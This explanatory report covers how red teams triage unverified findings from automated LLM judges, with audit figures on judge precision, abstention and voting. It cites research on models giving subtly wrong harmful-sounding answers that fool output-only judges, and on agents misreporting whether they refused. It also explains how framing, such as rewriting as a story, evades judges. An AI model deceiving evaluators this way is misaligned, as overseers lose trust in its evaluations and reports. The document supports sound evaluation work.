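# Triage of unverified red-team findings between automated judges and human owners

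## What is an unverified finding, and why does it arise?

Red teaming means deliberately attacking one's own system to find out how others could make it cause harm. Companies and researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and to agents, which are language models with tools for sending mail, editing files or browsing the web. Much of the work is automated. One AI model writes the attacks, and another, the judge, reads the record of each test and rules whether harm occurred. A ruling that a test shows harm or possible harm is called a flag, and a flagged test written up as a possible fault of the system is called a finding. A finding is unverified until someone obtains evidence that would settle whether the harm is real.

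Many findings can be verified from the transcript alone. If testers plant a fake password in a chatbot's instructions and the chatbot prints it, anyone who reads the transcript can see the leak. Findings are harder to verify when the harm, if any, happened outside what the transcript records, or when people who read the same transcript disagree about whether it shows harm.

### One campaign, from the attack to the owner

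Suppose a company gives its staff an office agent that can open shared files and send e-mail, and its red team wants to know whether an attacker could get confidential documents out of it. The team lists the harms to test for, and an attacking model turns the list into hundreds or thousands of requests, some blunt and some disguised as ordinary work. The software sends each request to the agent and records its reply and actions. The automated judge then reviews the records. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, the documentation for one such tool, describes this sequence of simulating attacks and then scoring each attack-response pair.

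Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, found the same structure in several open-source tools and wrote out the number that these campaigns usually report, the attack success rate:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here N is the number of attacks, xᵢ is one attack, M(xᵢ) is the tested system's response to it, and E is the judge, which returns 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. The rate is the average of the judge's verdicts, so replacing the judge can change it even if every attack and response stays the same. This happened in a test on Garak, a widely used scanner.

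Teams tolerate unverified findings because they have too much material to review. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse collections of attacks. One had run a competition that produced more than two million chats, and thought that even hiring people to read them all would be infeasible.

In one test from the office campaign, the attacking model asks the agent to e-mail a confidential document to a group address, and the agent does it. The trajectory, which is the full record of what the agent said and did, contains the request, the address and the mail system's confirmation, but not a list of the group's members. If the members are all employees entitled to the document, the agent did routine office work, but if one of them is an outsider, it leaked the document.

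*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives a similar example. In its version, the judge takes the message for routine internal mail and returns "no harm", although the group includes an external address. A more suspicious judge would have flagged the same record without being any better informed.

If the judge does flag it, the finding goes to a person for triage, which means sorting findings into those to dismiss, investigate or act on, and deciding in what order. Some products include this step. Palo Alto Networks' *Override Attack Success Status* describes a screen where staff read the judge's reasoning, correct individual verdicts and recalculate the system's risk score, with an audit trail of every correction. The judge's reasoning is not much use for the group e-mail because it rests on the same incomplete record, so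 the person doing triage has to look up the group's members or escalate the finding to someone with more knowledge or authority. The owner has authority over all of them, and is the named person who answers for the tested system and may accept, reduce or refuse the risk.

### Right and wrong flags

A judge that must answer yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The counts below come from OS-Harm, a public collection of 150 recorded computer tasks that people had labelled for harm. Setia and colleagues reproduced the results of OS-Harm's published judge, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

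| | Harm occurred | No harm occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags harm** | 39 true positives | 2 false positives (false alarms) |
| **Judge does not flag** | 22 false negatives (misses) | 87 true negatives |

Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are real harms, here 39 of 41, or 95%. Recall is the share of real harms that the judge flags, here 39 of 61, or 64%. The base rate is the share of all tests in which harm occurred, here 61 of 150, or 41%. Counting only the judge's flags would put it at 27%. When real harm is rarer, precision falls because harmless tests supply a larger share of the flags.

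Filling in such a table requires knowing which column each test belongs in. The OS-Harm labellers worked from the trajectories, which is fine for many kinds of misbehaviour but would not have helped with the group e-mail, because that record doesn't contain enough information for a person or the judge to decide. An unverified finding belongs in the top row, but until someone finds more evidence, nobody can say which column it belongs in, and so whether it raises or lowers the judge's precision.

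### The evidence that is missing

Unverified findings vary a good deal in what would settle them and whom to ask. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of gap: facts about the outside world that the supplied text omits, and facts that the judge never learned. In both cases, a judge confined to the text must rely on its prior assumptions. The practitioners' accounts suggest that there are more than two kinds.

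In the group e-mail case, the missing information is the **state**, the condition of the world after the agent has acted. The membership list is in the mail system, and an administrator or a program with permission to read the directory could fetch it in a minute. The agent's own account is a poor substitute. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) points out that an agent may claim to have refused after making the harmful call, or claim to have complied when it changed nothing.

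Some newer judges can inspect the system directly, which helps, but they can still miss an effect if they check too early or have no record of the system's earlier state. In one keylogging test that Setia and colleagues ran, the checker ran before the effect had appeared. In another test, the agent had deleted files, and the checker had access only to what remained, so it could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. The command log or a copy of the folder from before the test would have shown which files had been deleted.

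A finding can also stay unverified because checking it takes **expert knowledge**, even when the model's whole answer is available. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that machines cannot reliably judge instructions for making poison gas and that professionals have to assess their accuracy. Another made the same point about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, noting that a model asked how to build a bomb may give inaccurate or fictional steps that endanger nobody. A chemist or an explosives specialist could tell whether the steps are accurate, but none of the 22 practitioners reported working with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. In practice, this evidence is therefore often missing even though someone could provide it.

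The specialist can say that the bomb instructions would fail. Whether failed instructions still count as harm, given that the model went along with the request, is a question about the **rule**, and no amount of chemistry answers it. The interviews are full of such cases:

- Two participants could not decide whether a model that supplies the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song has infringed copyright. One of the two also removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of test attacks, because the labels did not fit his understanding of copyright violation.
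- A researcher working abroad struggled with prompts about smoking cannabis, since his home country and his host country had different laws.
- Some answers contain a harmful passage next to harmless ones, and some open with a refusal and then provide the harmful material anyway.

A numerical cut-off can hide this kind of doubt without removing it. Strands Agents, a toolkit whose red-teaming judge scores each attack from 0 to 1, counts any score of 0.3 or higher as a breach by default, including attacks that only got the agent to engage or to leak part of what the attacker wanted. Its documentation calls this setting deliberately conservative and suggests 0.7 for teams that want to count only substantial compromise. An answer that scores 0.5 is therefore a breach at the default setting but a successful defence at 0.7.

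A missing rule must come from the people who set policy for the system, usually the owner with a lawyer's advice. Sometimes the test itself is at fault. Erez and colleagues compared two judges, and where both did badly against a reference, they suspect that the attack's criterion for success may be ambiguous and suggest refining or removing the attack.

The interviews need to be read with caution because fifteen of the 22 participants were doctoral students, all had a background in computer science, and only three of the industry practitioners invited agreed to take part. A large company with a legal department may have written rules for song lyrics, but it is less likely to have written one for every mixed answer.

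**Context and intent** can be missing even when the state and the rule are both clear. Suppose the administrator looks up the group and finds an outsider, who is an auditor the finance director had asked to receive this document. Only the finance director, or someone who knows of the arrangement, can confirm this. A simulated attack may have no such person, so the author of the test has to state what the simulated user was allowed to do. The trajectory may well contain a claim of permission, but an attacker could have written it.

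Under the prompt reproduced in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026), the judge first decides whether the agent served the request and stayed within its permitted scope, and then separately decides whether the act was unsafe in itself. Under these instructions, a user's consent is not enough to establish safety.

Finally, the event **may not happen twice**. Practitioners described attacks that drew an unexpected response on one attempt and nothing on the next. If the stored record shows the agent sending the document, that happened even if a second run is clean. The team still doesn't know whether the system has a fault that will recur, or how often. Only repeated runs can show that, so the person to ask is whoever can restart the test with the same settings. The judge can also vary. One participant complained that an automated scorer gave different scores for the same prompt.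 A team that reruns the attack and the judge together cannot tell which of them changed, so it is better to have the judge score the original response again as a separate check.

One finding can run into several of these gaps in turn. The administrator fetches the membership list, and the only unfamiliar name on it belongs to a contractor. The state is now known, but the finding still depends on whether contractors count as outsiders, which the administrator has no authority to decide.

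### Why "cannot tell" needs its own entry

A judge that lacks the evidence to decide can abstain by answering that it cannot tell. An abstention means the test was inconclusive, whereas "no harm" is a conclusion about the system. If software records both the same way, they can't be told apart later. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming framework, keeps them separate by recording an attack's outcome as success, failure or undetermined.

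*AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version to 6,560 test runs of office-type agents. A run counted as unsafe if any of the warning signs defined in advance appeared. If none appeared, the run counted as safe only if the surviving records were good enough to support that verdict, and otherwise as inconclusive. Of the 128 inconclusive runs, 97 occurred because the system had failed to export the agent's files, and most of the others involved missing logs or an agent that broke down partway.

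The share of undecidable tests could easily be higher than two per cent in a campaign against a company's real mail system, because the designers included a case only if observable evidence would be available to decide it, and they ran everything in an environment they controlled. Of the 1,971 runs classed as safe, 543 had no confirmed contact between the agent and the planted attack. In most of those, the agent had bypassed the file or web page that carried it. Nothing bad happened in these runs, but they provide very little evidence about whether the agent would have resisted the attack.

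Forcing every result into a yes or no loses information. Strands Agents' *Reading the report* gives an example run of six attacks in which three breached the system, two failed, and one hit an error, leaving it unknown whether the defences would have held. The software excludes the error and reports three breaches in five, or 60%. However, each result also has a yes-or-no field called "passed", which is always true when an attack ends in an error. A programmer who tallied that field would get three breaches in six, or 50%, and would count an untested defence as a working one. Treating the error as a breach would give 67%. The documentation warns readers to use the three-valued field instead.

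An abstention can also be preserved in the data but overlooked in the queue. DefectDojo's *PyRIT* explains how DefectDojo, a program for tracking security findings, imports PyRIT's results. Successful attacks arrive with high severity, undetermined ones arrive with low severity and the explanation that "a human needs to read the conversation", and failed ones are not imported. The explanation is right, but the low ranking undermines it, because severity normally indicates how bad a fault is and here it reflects how little anyone knows. A team that works from the top of the list would reach the group e-mail after every demonstrated breach, even if the document had gone to a competitor. If an earlier program had recorded "undetermined" as "failure", the finding would never have entered the tracker.

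Averaging scores can also hide a judge's abstention. The judge instructions in *ATOBench* (2026), a test of automated penetration-testing agents, forbid averaging an answer of "insufficient evidence" with a numerical score. If one judge gives 0.9 and another abstains, storing the abstention as zero produces an average of 0.45, which neither judge's assessment supports.

Abstentions need to be counted as well as stored, because a judge could otherwise look excellent by answering only the easy cases. Setia and colleagues report coverage, the share of tests on which a judge gave any verdict, alongside every recall figure. One of their judges, which inspected only the state of the world, gave no verdict on 26 of 75 browser tests.

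People who label the tests also face the forced choice. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, consider a rater who thinks "yes" and "no" are both reasonable answers. If raters must pick one, two with exactly the same view can give opposite answers, and a judge that resolves the doubt differently looks mistaken. In the paper's experiments, a judge chosen for its agreement with forced labels could perform about a third worse than one chosen by methods that allow for such doubt. The paper proposes letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with instructions for when to use it.

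A "maybe" of this kind comes from an unclear rule, while the abstention on the group e-mail comes from a missing list of group members, so it is useful to store the reason with the answer. The next person to read "Cannot tell: group membership not in the record" knows to ask the mail administrator, but if the answer is only "harm", they will go back to a transcript that doesn't contain the list.

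## How often is an automated judge right when it flags harm?

In published audits, people confirm anywhere from about a fifth to more than nine-tenths of a judge's flags. The share varies partly because the judges differ, and partly because auditors choose different mixtures of answers and disagree about what counts as harm. In every audit, people label a set of answers, the judge rules on the same set, and the auditor treats the people's labels as correct. An audit can be no more accurate than those labels, some of which are unreliable.

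### The same answers under different judges

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 answers, taking the majority view of three human labellers as correct. One was the HarmBench classifier, which its developers trained only for this task. The other three were small general-purpose chat models that Gao instructed to answer yes or no. About 270 of the answers, or 45%, were harmful. The counts below were calculated from the precision and recall that Gao reports.

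| Judge | Flags | Real harms among them | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 315 | 263 | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 175 | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 47 | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 16 | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The classifier caught almost every harmful answer, but about one in six of its flags was false. The two Qwen models raised few false alarms because they flagged few answers at all. An owner who saw only the last row would believe that 3% of the attacks had worked, when 45% had.

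These three chat models are a poor guide to chat models in general because they are small and date from 2024. Gao also did not tune the instructions, so some of the misses may come from the wording. By contrast, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o, a larger model from the same period, missed none of the harmful answers that automated attacks had drawn out, but many of its flags were false. The researchers therefore used it as a first filter and had people read what it flagged. It was worse at catching harmful answers that human attackers had drawn out over several turns of conversation.

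The classifier also had an advantage in Gao's test, because the 596 answers come from the set that its developers assembled to validate it. It did less well on answers from elsewhere. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight evaluators on 1,040 answers that one automated attack had drawn from two of Meta's Llama models. The first author labelled every answer and counted 48 as harmful, just under 5%. The paper gives the numbers of misses and false flags for four of the evaluators, and the other figures in this table are calculated from those numbers.

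| Evaluator | Flags | Real harms among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 82% | 56% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's safety classifier) | 65 | 45 | 69% | 94% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 60% | 85% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 22% | 27% |

The HarmBench classifier's precision is almost the same as in Gao's test, but its recall has dropped from 97% to 56%. Two-thirds of its misses were one model's answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, so it missed most of the misinformation too. It also scores only the answer, not the request, and it flagged dozens of refusals, most of them replies to requests about bombs or other weapons. A reviewer could dismiss these refusals in seconds, but they would still make up a large part of the queue.

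It is easy to overlook how bad that last row is, because OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human labels on 92% of the answers. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 95%, since that is the share of harmless answers in the set. Auditors therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the human each flagged at their usual rate but independently of each other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For OpenAI Moderation, pₒ is 0.923 and pₑ is 0.903, which gives a kappa of 0.21. GPT-4o with written criteria for harm had the highest kappa of the eight evaluators, at 0.81.

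Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge tends to flag benign content or miss harmful content. Hu compared ten moderation models on the same items from the Safety-Flag benchmark, and one flagged 85% of the benign content.

The choice of judge can change which system looks safer, and so which one a team might choose. By the human labels, the attack worked about equally often on the two Llama models, at 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-3 look safer, with rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI Moderation made Llama-2 look safer, with rates of 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap was statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

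One person assigned all of these labels, using a criterion written after a pilot. The paper treats them as one of several possible reference points. With only 48 harmful answers, changing a few labels would noticeably change the recall figures.

### An audit that found judges close to guessing

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They used five methods to elicit harmful answers from four openly available models, one of which was to ask directly. They gathered 6,642 human labels and compared them with the verdicts of the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The main comparison used 2,746 answers, half of them harmful for every pairing of model and method, so guessing would score 50%.

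The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text, but 53% according to one of its captions. Overall accuracy for individual judges included figures of 51%, 54% and 59%. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answers. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for answers from Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for those from a larger Gemma model from Google.

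A judge that gives scores can look bad only because its cut-off is set in the wrong place. To test for this, the team varied the cut-off and calculated the area under the resulting curve, which equals the chance that the judge scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no cut-off would make it a good judge of those answers.

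How the team chose its answers explains much of this. Before labelling began, the researchers scored every answer with another judge, StrongREJECT, and kept only those above 0.5. This was sensible because most attacks fail, and people would otherwise have spent their time labelling plain refusals. But plain refusals are also the easiest answers for judges to classify. In the audit by Wan and colleagues, all eight evaluators passed 918 of the 1,040 answers as harmless and all eight flagged another 10. They disagreed on the remaining 112. OpenAI Moderation was 92% accurate overall but wrong on about two-thirds of those 112.

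So the results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* understate how often a judge is right across a whole campaign. They also cannot show how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the answers it did not flag. The filtered sample is still close to the right one for triage, because reviewers see only answers that some judge has already flagged. The four judges could hardly tell the real harms in that sample from the false alarms, and combining their verdicts did not solve the problem.

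The most useful figure for a triage team in this study would be StrongREJECT's precision, the share of its flags that were real, but the preprint reports it inconsistently. Of the 6,642 flagged answers, it lists 1,437 as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%). But 1,437 is 22% of 6,642, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped, and the precision was either 22% or 78%. The preprint also reports that the number of answers falls as the human harm score rises, which favours 22%. The abstract of the version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives the same total without the split, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

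The labellers scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. They judged whether the model went along with the request, so malicious code that could never run still counted. Requiring working content could only lower the share of real harms among the flags.

The study is also limited by the age of its four judges, which all date from 2024. The team says a large test was impractical because submitting harmful material for judgment often got accounts suspended. The results are strong evidence about a generation of open classifiers that many researchers still use, but weaker evidence about the best judges a company could use now.

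### Why other audits report high agreement

Several recent papers report that their judge agreed with people on about 95% of cases. These figures may be accurate, because the judges often had an easier task.

Some attacks have a clear criterion of success. For example, a log often shows whether a command ran, but it can't show whether a paragraph of fake news could hurt anybody. *SynChain* (2026) tests agents that operate computers, and its judge decides from the execution record whether the attack was carried out. People who did not know the judge's verdicts reviewed 100 of these records, using the task, the log and the files the agent had produced. They agreed with the judge on 96, and the other four were false positives.

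The **mix of cases** matters at least as much. Llama Guard 3, which many people have audited, is a good example. It was one of the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* and also supplied the attack success figures in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026). In the second paper, it agreed with two human raters on 92 of 97 answers, and its five errors were all false positives. The judge had not improved between the two papers, but the second paper's answers came from different models under different attacks, and nobody had filtered out the easy ones in advance.

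*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) also found that GPT-4o and several open models agreed closely with human labels. One person labelled all 534 cases, which covered eight kinds of judgment and had similar numbers of positive and negative labels. Only 34 of the cases concerned jailbreaks. The study eliminated weaker models round by round, so its main result describes only the models that remained.

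A judge can also score well without an easy mix of answers. *JailMeter* (2026) reports 97.27% accuracy (321 of 330) on a set from which its developers had removed the refusals. Its judge first extracts evidence from the answer, then counts the attack as successful only if the answer captures the malicious intent and is complete. The result suggests that an explicit rule helps even on hard cases. But the same team built both the judge and the test, so the result needs repeating on answers that somebody else has chosen and labelled.

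**Newer judges** are the remaining explanation, and the best evidence on them comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini score each answer three times: for compliance, for relevance to the attacker's goal, and for how many items it contained from a list of harmful details. An answer was flagged only if it passed all three cut-offs. On 600 answers with human labels, the judge raised 196 flags, of which 188 were correct (96% precision), and missed 58 of 246 real harms (76% recall). A rule that requires an answer to pass all three cut-offs will tend to miss harms rather than raise false flags.

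The audit also shows how uncertain human labels can be. The judge and the labellers initially disagreed on 84 answers. Reviewers relabelled those answers without seeing either verdict and agreed with the judge on 18, which raised the agreement between the judge and the human labels from 86% to 89%. Relabelling could not have lowered the agreement, because the reviewers checked only the disagreements. They did not recheck answers on which the judge and the labeller had made the same mistake.

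None of these audits used a leading model of late 2026 as the judge. The paper by Wan and colleagues came out in November 2026 but used GPT-4o for its prompted judges, and GPT-5.4-mini is a small model. Stronger models may well be more precise, but a team that wants to use one will have to label some of its own answers to find out.

### What rare harm does to precision

The 96% precision in FAR.AI's audit depends on how the answers were sampled. Of the 600 answers, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the attacks often broke, and the team balanced those 400 between flagged and unflagged answers. The other 200 were drawn at random from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which resisted the attacks. None of those 200 was a real jailbreak, and the judge wrongly flagged two of them.

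The judge hadn't become much more careless on the resistant models. There was simply no real harm for it to find. If b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the share of harmless answers that the judge flags, then

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

In the whole sample, the judge flagged 76.4% of harmful answers (r) and 2.3% of harmless ones (f). Since 41% of the answers were harmful, the formula gives a precision of 96%. If the judge kept the same error rates while harm became rarer, precision would fall to 79% at a base rate of 10%, to 25% at 1%, and to 3% at 0.1%. As a company improves its system's defenses, a larger share of the same judge's flags on red-team findings will therefore be false.

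The judge's error rates vary with the model that wrote the answers. The judge flagged 1% of harmless answers from the two resistant models, compared with 3% for Grok and almost 5% for Gemini. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) also found that the HarmBench classifier's false positives depended on which model had written the answers. Precision measured on one system is therefore a weak guide to precision on another.

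### Style, context and consistency

A model's writing style can change after an update, and the judge may then assess its answers differently even though they are no more or less harmful. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 answers, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each answer as a bullet list, as news and as a story, and people then labelled the rewritten versions. Their labels matched the original ones almost perfectly, so the harmful answers were still harmful after rewriting.

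The judges were less steady. In the story version, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful answers, up from 12%, ShieldGemma missed 70%, up from 50%, and WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer but flagged 18% of harmless answers, up from 12%. Bullet lists made little difference and, if anything, reduced errors. With 50 harmful answers, each one is worth two percentage points, so the smaller changes could be noise, but the HarmBench classifier missed twelve that it had caught before. Eiras et al. and Gao also found that harmless-looking framing around harmful text can mislead judges.

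*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 automated judges by giving them new information or a different definition of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed a ruling when the context or definition differed from their prior assumptions. This could affect findings that depend on an owner's rule. For example, if an owner decides that contractors may receive a certain document, adding that rule to the judge's instructions may not stop the flags.

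Rerunning a judge is a weak check on whether its verdict is right, because a biased judge can repeat the same error. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, examined 21 judges from nine providers over about 541,000 judgments, including leading models of April 2026. Two judges in commercial use repeated their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 but had a severe position bias, favouring an answer because of where it stood in a pair. On one benchmark, correcting for chance lowered the judges' agreement with the reference answers by 33 to 41 percentage points.

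These tests measured general answer quality, and a red-team judge usually rules on one answer at a time, so position bias may not carry over. Repeating the judgment is still a weak check, because a judge that mistakes a refusal about bombs for bomb-making advice is likely to make the same mistake again. Five identical flags on one transcript are therefore little better evidence than one.

### Answers that sound dangerous but are wrong or useless

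Many false positives come from answers that engage with a harmful request but provide nothing useful. In its manual checks, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* found false positives in which the model asked the attacker clarifying questions, described the image or recording that carried the request, or wrote fiction containing nothing anyone could use in reality. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, GPT-4o's false flags included answers that covered only part of the request, were harmful but unrelated to it, or merely repeated text the attacker had supplied. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) identifies the same weakness in judges built on language models and reports better results after adding finer criteria to the judge's instructions and training it further.

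A reviewer can spot a clarifying question at once, but a wrong answer that looks complete is much harder to catch. To measure how often jailbroken models give such answers, researchers can jailbreak a model and then ask it questions with known answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) did this and found that some jailbreaks cut the model's usefulness by up to 91%. It found no clear link between how often a jailbreak got past the refusal and how much it reduced the model's ability, and more capable models did no better. From these results, a reviewer might have assumed that many alarming answers were useless.

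That assumption is no longer safe. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models with five sets of science questions. On average, the small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance, while Opus 4.6 at its highest effort lost only 7.7%. Performance fell more on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning than on tasks that needed recall. This may partly explain why the earlier work, which used mathematics problems, found different results. The researchers all work at Anthropic and tested only its models, but their advice that developers should not count on jailbreaks to spoil the answers seems right for any strong model.

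An answer can also be wrong because the model is being dishonest. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, by Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), found that some leading models respond to malicious requests with text that sounds harmful but contains subtle errors that make it harmless in practice, even when they have other options, such as refusing. This behavior had no apparent cause and varied unpredictably between models of the same family, but more capable models were better at it. The false answers fooled every judge tested that looked only at the model's output.

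The team could detect the deception with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity while it writes. Probes require access to the tested model's internals, which a company that rents its model from a supplier usually won't have. Such a company still needs an expert to check the content.

Whether a flag on such an answer is a false positive depends on the team's rule for harm. Even if the rule counts compliance as harm, the verdict can still be unclear, because the model only appeared to comply. The audits use different rules. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted compliance whether or not the content would work. Wan and colleagues did the same for weapons and hacking but required a plausible harmful consequence for fake news. Timm and colleagues asked whether a technical answer was specific enough for an expert to assess, but did not have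 an expert assess it.

The precision figures from these three audits therefore don't measure the share of flags that led to working dangerous content. Suppose that 90% of a judge's flags are correct by a compliance standard and that 70% of the compliant answers would work. Only 63% of the flags would then lead to something an attacker could use. The 70% is invented for this example, and the results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that the real share will rise as models improve.

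### Correcting a reported success rate

Once a team knows its judge's precision, it can remove the false positives from a reported attack success rate by multiplying the two, as Gao recommends:

corrected rate ≈ reported rate × precision

Suppose a red team runs 10,000 attacks and the judge flags 500, for a reported rate of 5%. Staff read 100 of the flags, picked at random, and find that 60 are real. The corrected rate is 5% × 0.60, or 3%. Because staff read only 100 flags, the judge's precision (the share of all its flags that are real) could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 69%, so the corrected rate lies between about 2.5% and 3.5%. The sample has to be random because if staff read the most alarming flags first, their precision estimate will probably be too high.

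The correction can reverse a comparison. Say a second system has a reported rate of only 4%, but 90% of its flags are real. Its corrected rate is 3.6%, so it is the more vulnerable of the two. A team that applied the first system's precision to both would have ranked them in the wrong order. Each system and each kind of attack therefore needs its own sample of flags.

The kind of attack matters most when an attack makes many attempts at the same request, because researchers usually count the request as a success if the judge flags any answer. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, the chance of at least one false flag in a thousand harmless answers is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the correction for precision.

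Several flags on the same request are better evidence than one. If each flag has a probability p of being real and a request has K flags, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. If p is 0.6, that chance is 60% with one flag and 94% with three. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) averages this chance over all requests to get its corrected success rate. The formula assumes the flags are independent, but they often won't be. If the judge misreads a particular kind of refusal, it may misread all three answers for the same reason, and the true chance could be much nearer to 60%.

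The same paper notes that an attack that uses a judge's score to improve itself gets better at whatever raises the score, including triggering the judge's mistakes. A precision figure measured before the optimisation may therefore be too high afterwards. The team should draw its sample from the flags that the finished attack produced.

A team can also change the judge instead of correcting for its errors. Erez and colleagues replaced the judge in attack categories where evaluators disagreed and added a step to verify the verdicts. These changes raised a scanner's reliability from 72% to 89%.

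Multiplying a judge's reported harm rate by its precision does not account for harm the judge missed. In Gao's audit, this correction lowers the HarmBench classifier's rate from 53% to 44%, very close to the 45% that people found. For Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, it lowers the rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, less than a fifth of the true rate. Nearly all of Qwen's flags were correct, but it failed to flag most of the harmful answers, so those never entered the sample that people read.

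## Does asking more judges settle a doubtful finding?

Running the same judge again mostly repeats its mistakes, so many red teams send a flagged finding to several different judges. This helps if the judges make different mistakes, but they share many mistakes and usually all read the same incomplete record. A split vote is a useful sign that a finding is doubtful, but the vote rarely settles it.

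### Ways of combining verdicts

The simplest rules count votes. A team can keep a flag if any judge raises it, if a majority does, or only if all of them do. Some teams require more than a majority but not all, such as four of five. Others have another model decide when the judges disagree, or have two models argue the case before a third decides.

Majority voting draws its appeal from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, explain, a group's majority tends to reach the right answer if its members are usually right and don't influence or copy one another. If an odd number M of judges are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

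P = Σ C(M, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (M + 1)/2 to k = M

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of M. Five judges who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 94% of the time, and nine do so 98% of the time.

For triage, it matters which errors a rule removes. Suppose 1,000 tests include 50 real harms, and each of five judges flags 80% of the harmful answers and 10% of the harmless ones. The "independent" columns below assume the judges err independently. The "shared" columns assume that on 40% of the tests all five react to the same feature of the answer, such as an alarming tone, and return the same verdict, right or wrong. Each judge has the same error rates in both cases.

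| Rule | Independent: real harms / false alarms | Precision | Shared: real harms / false alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40 / 95 | 30% | 40 / 95 | 30% |
| Any of five | 50 / 389 | 11% | 46 / 271 | 14% |
| Three of five | 47 / 8 | 85% | 44 / 43 | 51% |
| Four of five | 37 / 0 | 99% | 38 / 38 | 50% |
| All five | 16 / 0 | over 99% | 26 / 38 | 40% |

If the judges' errors are independent, requiring more votes removes nearly all the false alarms but also rejects some findings of real harm. When the judges share errors, 38 false alarms pass every voting rule because all five judges make the same mistakes. Requiring five votes instead of three then rejects 18 findings of real harm and only five false alarms.

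### How many judges a panel is worth

Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. In the shared-error example ρ is 0.4, so the five judges are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. Adding more judges could never raise that number above 1/ρ, or 2.5.

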